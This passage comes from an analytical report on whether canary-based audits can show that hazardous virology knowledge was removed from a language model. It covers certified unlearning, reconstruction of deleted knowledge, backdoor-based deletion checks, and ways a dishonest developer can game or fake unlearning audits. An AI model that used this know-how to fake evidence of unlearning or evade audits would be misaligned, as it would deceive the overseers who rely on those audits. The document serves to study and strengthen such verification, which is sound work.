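| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 10⁴³⁴ |

For 10,000 hazardous documents, the factor is e^1000, a number with 435 digits, so the guarantee permits practically any difference between a model trained on the documents and one that was not. With a positive δ, the guarantee fails at far fewer documents. If δ is 0.00001 for one document, the combined allowance for 100 documents is about 2, and an allowance of 1 already permits any difference.

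A useless guarantee doesn't prove that the documents had a large effect, but in the laboratory technique example they did. Without the 10,000 papers, the count would be close to zero instead of 9,000.

A stricter guarantee would protect the group but destroy much of the model's useful knowledge. For the group's ε to be 1, each document would need an ε of 0.0001. The noise in the published count would then have a standard deviation of about 14,000, more than the count itself. That much noise would hide the hazardous finding, but if the guarantee covered all the training data, it would also hide any harmless finding supported by a similar number of documents.

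Sarmasarkar and colleagues stress that certified unlearning avoids this multiplication because its guarantee covers the whole forget set at once. A certified procedure applied to the count would have to produce nearly the same number as counting only the remaining papers. But if another 500 papers outside the forget set report that the technique works, that number is 500, and readers still learn that the technique works.

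Some of those 500 may be papers that the developer should have listed but overlooked. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Goel and others tried to remove the effect of corrupted training data. Methods designed to delete a known set of examples failed badly when the researchers had identified only part of the corrupted data. Such methods remove the influence of the listed documents, but not that of unlisted documents of the same kind.

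### Rebuilding what was deleted

Even if the list is complete, the model keeps the parts from which it could reconstruct the missing knowledge. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) give an example in *UnUnlearning*. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. If a developer perfectly unlearns the concept of a tiger, the model still knows what a cat is, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. A user can define a tiger in the prompt, under any name, and the model can then reason about tigers as before.

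Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and argue that even exact unlearning cannot prevent it. If a developer deleted every use of the word "bomb" from the training data, a user could still describe a substance with the right properties, and a model trained on enough chemistry might supply the recipe. The developer could delete the chemistry too, but then the model could no longer help with schoolwork. Bogen and colleagues similarly point out that it is possible to derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry.

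*UnUnlearning* reports no experiments, and how much its argument matters depends on what the user has to supply. Somebody who must paste in most of a protocol gets less from the model than somebody who only has to describe a goal. But the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did well once they were given the relevant abstracts. Even a little help from the model can be decisive, as when Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who has a recipe and only needs a difficult step explained, or who lacks a single reaction that is innocuous in itself.

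Shumailov and colleagues recommend filters that check users' prompts and the model's answers, but the developer in the running case couldn't enforce these once the weights were public. The institute's capability claim would have to cover prompting the model with supplied documents, among other methods.

### Inference from scattered evidence

A model may also work out a missing fact without help from the user. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can infer facts that no training document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and five places with made-up names such as "City 50337". Each known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place it was paired with, and the distances contained some random error. The training data included about 5,000 examples for each of the five places.

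When the researchers then asked which city a made-up name stood for, the models correctly named the city, such as Paris, 56% of the time, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning. They also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. GPT-3.5 essentially failed the task when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had made the inference during training.

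In an experiment similar to the count of virology papers, researchers trained models on the results of single coin tosses, with coins that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The researchers could identify the right coin from the probabilities that the models gave for each bias in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. No single toss matters much to this conclusion, so deleting a few would hardly change it.

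These results show that the mechanism exists, but they are weak evidence that a model would rediscover dangerous virology. The training sets were narrow and contained thousands of relevant examples for each hidden fact. In the city task, the model already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it. Models performed poorly on a harder task, which required them to identify two arithmetic functions from mixed examples that didn't name either one. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

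The ability seems to grow with the model. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models first learned facts about fictitious chatbots, and GPT-4o could then infer which chatbot had produced examples in its later training data. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability, and even GPT-4o did not manage it for every behaviour tested. All these models are now old, and Treutlein and colleagues did not let theirs reason step by step, which an ordinary user would allow. A small or old model's failure is therefore a poor guide to what the developer's large model could infer from its retain set.

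Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may still answer questions about deleted material. They don't count this as a failure of unlearning if the answer comes from data the developer was entitled to keep. That rule is sensible for a copyright or privacy request, where the objection is to the use of particular documents. It doesn't help the institute, which objects to the answer whatever its source.

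### When a few documents carry the capability

The case for canaries is stronger when a capability depends on a few rare documents. Bogen and colleagues accept that some data, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are dangerous enough to be worth removing individually. Like a canary, such data contain long, specific details that are hard to infer from general principles. If those details appear in only three documents, removing the influence of all three may remove the details from the model. A strong canary test would then be relevant to the capability, if the other premises also hold.

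Triantafillou and colleagues offer a way to describe the difference. Imagine training data made up of shapes, with a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises circles, because many others remain, but it no longer recognises the star. They use two measures from earlier work to explain this:

self-influence of document i = P(model predicts i correctly, trained with i) − P(same, trained without i)

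cross-influence of i on j = P(model predicts j correctly, trained with i) − P(same, trained without i)

Deleting a document with high self-influence and low cross-influence makes the model worse at predicting that document but has little effect on anything else. If the document's cross-influence is also high, the model gets worse at other things too. Deleting a set of documents can remove a hazardous capability only if together they have high cross-influence on the hazardous tasks.

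Measuring the influence of documents one at a time can miss information that several of them share. If three papers each contain the same crucial fact, deleting any one changes nothing, so all three appear to have no influence. The developer should therefore delete the whole forget set at once. It could train two small models, one with the forget set and one without, and test both on hazardous questions whose wording appears in neither training set.

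Suppose, hypothetically, that a model trained on all the data scores 64% on four-option questions, which means it can answer 52% of them after correcting for guessing. If a model trained without the forget set scores 28%, it can answer only 4%, so the forget set accounted for 92% of the capability and premise 2 is nearly true for this test. If the model trained without the forget set instead scores 55%, it can still answer 40%, so the forget set accounted for only 23% and even perfect unlearning would leave most of the hazardous capability in place.

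The filtered protein models of Maiwald and colleagues still got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as they grew. An experiment at a single small size would have missed this improvement. The developer should repeat the comparison at several model sizes and check whether the capability rises with size in the models trained without the forget set.

When retraining is too expensive even for this, Yoon and colleagues suggest other reference models, such as the best checkpoint from before the documents entered training. This works only if the documents arrived late. The checkpoint will also lack whatever the model learned from harmless data afterwards, so a low score from it might reflect its shorter training. The institute should give any reference model the same prompts, tools and supplied documents it would allow an attacker.

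If the reference model turns out to be safe, certified unlearning does limit the danger. Let "capable" mean that some method within the stated class and budget exceeds the maximum success rate. The inequality then gives

P(unlearned model is capable) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is capable) + δ

With ε = 0.1, a negligible δ and a 1% chance that retraining produces a capable model, the limit is 1.1%. This limit covers every method in the class, including further training, because "capable" defines a set of models. At ε = 8 the right-hand side exceeds 1, so there is no limit. A canary audit cannot show that ε is as small as this argument needs, because it bounds ε only from below. It also does not test whether the retrained model is capable.

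## Whether canaries can stand in for hazardous knowledge

Suppose experiments with small retrained models have persuaded the institute that removing the virology documents would remove the capability (premise 2). Passing the canary test is then evidence about those documents only if the developer's procedure treated them the same way as the canaries (premise 3) and the hazardous knowledge was no harder to remove than the canaries (premise 4).

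### What "worst case" means for removal

Privacy auditors address a similar problem by using extreme canaries. A differential privacy guarantee covers every possible record, however strange, so an auditor may test it with whichever record leaks most. If she can barely detect a canary built to be memorable, she has reason to expect ordinary emails to leak less. She can only presume this, because another canary might leak more.

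For removal she needs a canary that is hard to remove, which is not the same as one that is easy to detect:

trace left = trace before unlearning × share that survives

The new-token canaries of Panda and colleagues were the easiest to detect in GPT-2, so the first factor was large. But training adjusts a token's vocabulary entry mainly when that token appears, so much of the trace probably sits in that one entry. A developer could erase most of the trace by resetting the entry, without removing any of the virology. These canaries may therefore be among the worst for a removal audit, even though they are the best for a privacy audit.

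An auditor can test certified unlearning with any canaries, because its guarantee covers every forget set and any canary that survives is evidence against it. Heuristic methods have no such guarantee, and each struggles with different data. In experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues, for example, further training on the retain set worked on one kind of poison but not on noise canaries. The hardest canary for one method to remove may be easy for another, so the auditor can't rely on a single worst case for all methods. She has to ask how her canaries differ from the hazardous knowledge, and whether each difference makes the removal look more or less complete than it is.

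### Copies, wording and timing

Auditors often plant a canary once, while a useful virology fact may appear in dozens of papers. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such differences in repetition. They trained open language models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, synthetic biographies and test questions into the training data. They randomly chose how many times to insert each item: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. The items inserted zero times serve as controls, like the canaries that a coin toss leaves out.

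The table gives their results for biographies in the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens. The last column is calculated from those results, assuming that the losses follow two bell curves of equal width and that the auditor tests at the 5% level.

| Copies of each biography | Chance that a planted biography has a lower loss than an unplanted one | Biographies needed in each group for 80% power |
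|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | about 680 |
| 4 | 65.2% | about 40 |
| 16 | 89.7% | about 4 |
| 64 | 100% | fewer than 4 |
| 256 | 100% | fewer than 4 |

When a biography was planted only once, there was almost nothing for unlearning to remove. If the developer planted each canary once but the hazardous facts appear 60 times, a clean result covers only the easy case of removing text that appeared once. Noise canaries are easier to detect than ordinary text after a single appearance, but repetition matters for other canaries too. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that planting a rare-token canary 16 times instead of once doubled the measured leakage.

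The same number of copies can leave a stronger memory of an item in one model than in another. It left a weaker memory after 500 billion tokens of training than after 100 billion, and the larger Hubble models memorised items after fewer copies than the smaller ones. These results concern how well a model learns an item, not how hard the item is to remove. Still, Wei, Godbole and colleagues hold the number of copies fixed when they compare unlearning methods, and cite 2025 work by Krishnan and others to support treating frequency as a confounder.

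A canary phrase also usually appears in one wording, whereas scientists describe the same finding in many. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained additional models on paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. They tried to recover personal details from the person's name alone, which is the hardest version of the attack. At high copy counts, they succeeded more often with the eight-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than with the one trained on exact copies. A removal method that only stops a model from completing one fixed phrase could therefore pass a canary test but leave behind a fact that the model learned from varied sources. However, training on paraphrased MMLU questions did not help the models answer the originals.

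Timing may be the difference most likely to mislead an audit. Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that the final model had not retained items inserted only during the first quarter of training. Those items had faded without repeated exposure. Inserting the same items only during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them over the whole run. Ordinary text doesn't repeat a random canary, but textbooks and later papers keep repeating virology, so canaries can fade on their own while the model retains the hazardous knowledge. Because of this fading, Shkabrii and colleagues took their 48 noise canaries from the end of pretraining.

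The developer can also distinguish fading from removal by leaving some canaries out of the forget set. Suppose the average noise reading is 0.5 before unlearning. The developer runs its unlearning procedure, then fine-tunes the model for several weeks to make it a better assistant. Afterwards the average reading is 0.1 for canaries in the forget set and 0.2 for those left out. The reading fell by 0.4 for the first group, but it also fell by 0.3 for the canaries nobody had tried to remove. With 750 canaries in each group, the remaining difference of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.05, so it is only weak evidence that the unlearning had a specific effect on its targets.

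### Strings, skills and connected facts

A random string is useful only for being recognised, but the institute is worried about a skill. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single pretraining run, and one of them shows that planted data can produce the beginnings of a skill. They replaced 0.09% of the training data with synthetic school-mathematics problems. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve some problems that needed more steps than any in its training data, though the effect was small but statistically significant. Models below about half a billion parameters did not acquire the ability.

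The Hubble models mostly learned test questions by rote instead. They improved on questions they had seen, sometimes after a single copy, but with few exceptions did no better on unseen questions from the same tests. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, they did worse on unseen questions. An auditor who confirms that a model has lost such planted questions has learned about its rote memory, but not whether a skill like the mathematics survived.

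Invented facts are closer to hazardous knowledge than random strings are, but they may still be unusually easy to remove. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) compares unlearning on two benchmarks: TOFU, which uses facts about fictitious authors that a model learns in fine-tuning, and RWKU, which uses real-world knowledge from pretraining. The unlearning methods worked much better on TOFU, and attempts to draw out leftover knowledge barely changed the TOFU results. The paper suggests that this is because the unlearning method has direct access to TOFU's test questions. Another possible explanation is that the model learned the invented facts late and superficially, as Deeb and Roger suspected in their birthday experiment. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, but either would make the removal of invented facts planted in fine-tuning a poor guide to the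 removal of virology knowledge learned in pretraining.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a fact may persist through correlated information after a model appears to have forgotten it. A random canary has no correlated facts, so nothing else in the model can help restore it.

The same connections can make unlearning remove more than intended. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a model the occupations and university subjects of fictitious people, assigned so that neither could be inferred from the other, and then removed some of the occupations. RMU reduced accuracy on the same people's university subjects from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%. In a similar test, Wei, Godbole and colleagues tried to remove half of the items planted 256 times and keep the other half. All three methods, including RMU, also damaged the items they were supposed to keep. Such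 a method might remove hazardous facts that the developer never listed because they resemble listed ones, and testing with an isolated canary would not reveal this either.

### When the canary is the harder case

Most of the differences so far suggest that canaries are too easy, but a canary study of personal data suggests the opposite. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, started from the 535,703 emails in the Enron collection. Houston's area code, 713, appears in them 135,307 times, and Allentown's, 484, appears once. A random forget set will almost never include an email with a rare code.

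The researchers took a random set of emails with phone numbers and made a second version in which they changed only the area code, to 484. They trained one model on the original emails and another on the altered ones, applied the same unlearning method to each, and compared both with a single model retrained without either set. Their measure was

leakage = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

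The altered data leaked at least 20% more in most cases across six unlearning methods, three membership tests, three datasets and two language models. Leakage depends on AUC, the chance that a membership test ranks a forgotten email above one the model never saw. If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.50, an AUC of 0.60 after unlearning means a leakage of 0.20. An AUC of 0.62 means a leakage of 0.24, which is 20% more.

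Since each pair of emails differed only in the rare detail, that detail must have caused the extra leakage. The model may have memorised the unusual emails more strongly to begin with, or the unlearning may have removed a smaller share of them, but the measure cannot distinguish these explanations. Which canaries the institute needs depends on the hazard. An unusual canary is a cautious stand-in for a routine paper that resembles thousands of others. If the danger lies in a rare procedure full of odd details, ordinary-looking canaries will be too easy a test.

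Noise canaries may also be hard to remove if, as Pawelczyk and colleagues suggested, poisons move the model in directions that the retain set does not affect. A linear model with two weights makes the idea concrete. For an example with input x, the gradient of the squared error is proportional to

(prediction − target) · x

so each training step moves the weights along x. Suppose every retained example has the form (x₁, 0), and a canary with input (0, 1) has pushed the second weight from 0 to 5. Further training on the retained examples can change the first weight, but it will leave the second at 5 however long it runs.

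Random noise in thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost everything, so it may survive in much the same way. Virology shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with the biology in the retain set, so further training on that biology will alter what the model learned from the virology papers, and might overwrite or reinforce it. A developer could therefore fail the noise test even though the virology is gone, or pass it even though the textbooks have preserved the virology.

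### Equal treatment

Premise 3 can fail even if the developer is honest. The developer has an exact list of its canaries, but it has to find the hazardous documents with keywords or a classifier, which will miss some. If it adds the listed canaries to the forget set, unlearning covers every canary but only some of the hazardous documents. The developer might also tune the unlearning procedure to the canaries by adjusting it until the canary readings look good.

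A developer that wants to mislead has more options, and researchers have studied these in a setting where the user plants the test data. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer et al., 2020; published in 2022 as *Athena*) uses a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer. A user adds the pattern to some of her photographs and gives those the same false label before uploading them to a company. If the company trains a model on them, the model learns to give that label whenever it sees the pattern. The user later asks the company to delete her data and checks whether the pattern still produces the false label.

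If a user tests 30 photographs and there are ten possible labels, a model that never saw her data would give the chosen label about three times. A model that retains her data would give it about 24 times if the backdoor works 80% of the time. A cut-off of ten separates these cases almost perfectly. The user can run this test just by querying the service, without the weights or a retrained model.

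A backdoor check on data deletion depends on the company treating a user's marked photographs like the rest of her data. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zhang and others showing that a dishonest provider can game such checks. A backdoor that still works is evidence that the data remain, since it is hard to explain otherwise, but a passed check may show only that the company addressed what the check measures.

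The difficulty extends beyond backdoors. Qu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Learn to Unlearn*, consider it nearly impossible to tell from a model's outputs alone whether its owner carried out approximate unlearning. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that inspecting the weights cannot settle the matter either, because training on different datasets can produce the same model. An owner could therefore present an unchanged model as the product of a dataset without the deleted records. They conclude that an owner can only offer proof that it ran a particular algorithm, one designed for outside scrutiny. The exact replay from training logs that Abdullah X described is roughly such an algorithm, because an outsider with the logs could repeat the run and compare the weights.

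Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) point out in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* that model owners can falsify evidence of unlearning, but also that a curious auditor can infer sensitive facts about the training data even with limited access. In the running case, the sensitive data include the hazardous documents, which is a reason to restrict who runs the audit.

### Audits that need no planted data

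The developer in the running case may have planted nothing before pretraining. Several papers from 2026 offer audits for that situation.

Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, look for random strings already in the data. Software repositories and discussion sites contain many cryptographic hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses. Each comes from a known random process, so an auditor can generate any number of new strings of the same kind. An Ethereum address, for example, has 160 bits, so a new one will practically never match an address in the training data. The process that created the original string provides the randomness that would otherwise come from a coin toss.

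The auditor mixes each real identifier with fresh ones and ranks the group by how well the model predicts each string. Suppose she uses 50 identifiers from the forget set and 19 fresh strings for each. If the model has no trace of the real identifiers, each has a 5% chance of ranking first in its group. On average 2.5 would rank first, and six or more would do so in only about 4% of audits. Rossi and colleagues found 293 identifiers in the validation and test portion of the Pile, a public training dataset; that portion is about 0.2% of the dataset. They built the method to audit differential privacy and to detect whether a model trained on a given dataset, but the same ranking would work after unlearning.

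Using random identifiers that already appear in real documents solves part of the equal-treatment problem, because a developer would struggle to find them all and handle them separately. The method suits hazardous code better than virology papers, which contain fewer random strings. The auditor must also check that an identifier has no copies outside the forget set, since a widely quoted hash would survive a perfect deletion of that set. A hash is still a string learned by rote, so this method does not strengthen premise 4.

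In *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a framework inspired by "proof of ignorance" that requires no planted data, retrained reference model or large set of practice models. They tested ten unlearning methods on six datasets and report that the framework resists attempts to fake unlearning and extends to large language models. They found that Hessian-based methods fail to unlearn the requested data even when they have a formal certificate. Sarmasarkar and colleagues, who class Hessian-based unlearning as a heuristic method, also found that it left a large trace.

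The two audits disagree about further training. Ye and colleagues found that methods based on fine-tuning can unlearn effectively, whereas Sarmasarkar and colleagues found large traces after further training on the retain set. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) tests whether the unlearned model is closer to a retrained model or to the original. Fine-tuning and two other methods failed this test, and only a method that trains on random labels passed. Ribero used simplified versions of the methods, and the studies used different models and data, which may explain the conflicting results. Until somebody runs these audits on the same models, the institute should not accept a pass from one of them alone. Ribero's test also needs a retrained model for comparison, which the developer of a very large model rarely has.

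Another approach changes the model so that an outsider can see that unlearning was carried out. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) defines auditability as how clearly a comparison of the original and unlearned models separates forgotten examples from retained ones. None of the eleven existing methods it tested was auditable while also forgetting well, preserving performance and resisting membership inference. The paper therefore adds a training step after unlearning that widens the gap between forgotten and retained examples, and hides the resulting signature from ordinary users. This can help someone confirm that a company acted on a removal request. It is less useful to the institute, because a developer can widen the gap deliberately, and a wide gap is evidence only that the model treats the listed documents differently. The model may still contain the knowledge they taught.

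### A stronger design

Before pretraining its next model, the developer could plan an audit and plant material that resembles hazardous knowledge much more closely than random noise does. The following design combines methods from the studies above, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

An independent laboratory writes 2,400 harmless technical facts about invented plant viruses. For example, one virus might turn the petals of an imaginary tulip one of four colours. The laboratory draws the true colour at random so that a model cannot infer it from general knowledge, whereas Gemma could infer the answers to some of TOFU's questions about authors. It then randomly assigns 400 facts to each of six groups, in which each fact has 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. Each copy is a differently worded document, and the copies are spread throughout training.

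The laboratory writes a second set of canaries, equal in size to the first, about an unrelated subject such as invented railway signals. These facts should remain in the model after virology is removed. If they disappear too, either the procedure has damaged the model in general or the test no longer works on it.

The two sets together contain about 273,000 short documents, or 27 million tokens at 100 tokens per document. Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted about three times as many tokens into their models without measurable loss of general ability.

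The laboratory keeps the key, which records the true answers and the number of copies of each fact. The developer receives the documents mixed into a much larger delivery of ordinary text. It uses a written definition of the topic, not a list of canaries, to decide what to unlearn, and hands over the final weights before the laboratory reveals anything. A determined developer could still look for the invented documents by searching for viruses that no outside source mentions, so the laboratory should compare how often the developer's classifier flags invented documents and real hazardous ones. If it flags 99% of the invented documents and 80% of a sample of the real ones, premise 3 has failed.

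The auditor then asks four-option questions about each group. If the model answers 25% of the 400 questions in a group correctly, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its accuracy is 28.6%, which means it still knows at most about 5% of those facts. She can repeat the test after a relearning attack, in which she trains the model on some of the invented facts and tests it on others. Because the model learned all 400 facts in the same training run, the limit applies to this model and not to the developer's method in general.

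Planting canaries in different numbers of copies lets the auditor measure how survival after unlearning varies with repetition. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0% of the facts with one or four copies survive unlearning, compared with 2% of those with 16 copies, 9% of those with 64 and 22% of those with 256. An audit with only single-copy canaries would have reported complete removal. The trend suggests that a hazardous fact found in 1,000 documents would be even more likely to survive.

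She could also match the invented facts to the hazardous ones by how accurately the model answers questions about them before unlearning. Bordt and Pawelczyk showed one way to control this accuracy. Every 1,000 training steps, their program measured the probability the model assigned to a set of invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared in the remaining training data. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. The laboratory could aim for the model's accuracy on real virology questions, as long as it applies each adjustment to a whole randomly chosen group.

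To test something closer to a skill, the laboratory can plant facts that the model has to combine. One document might state that a virus affects tulips with a certain gene, and another that a certain variety carries the gene. No document would state that the virus affects that variety. If the model can still work this out after unlearning, it has kept an ability that tests of single facts would not detect.

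Even this design requires a good deal of extrapolation. The invented facts have at most 256 copies, while some hazardous facts may have thousands. Chains of two facts are far simpler than the knowledge needed for a laboratory project, and the retain set contains no textbook to support knowledge of an imaginary tulip virus. If the developer runs the design on a small model to save money, it must also extrapolate to a larger one, and the Hubble results suggest that a larger model will memorise the same facts from fewer copies.

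The developer could test part of that extrapolation on a real but harmless subject, such as the history of coins. It would plant invented facts about coins, make the model unlearn the whole subject with ten different methods, and measure how much invented and real knowledge survives each one. If the two amounts rise and fall together, the institute has evidence that it can estimate one from the other. But if methods that erase the invented facts leave the real ones in place, it should not rely on invented facts about viruses.
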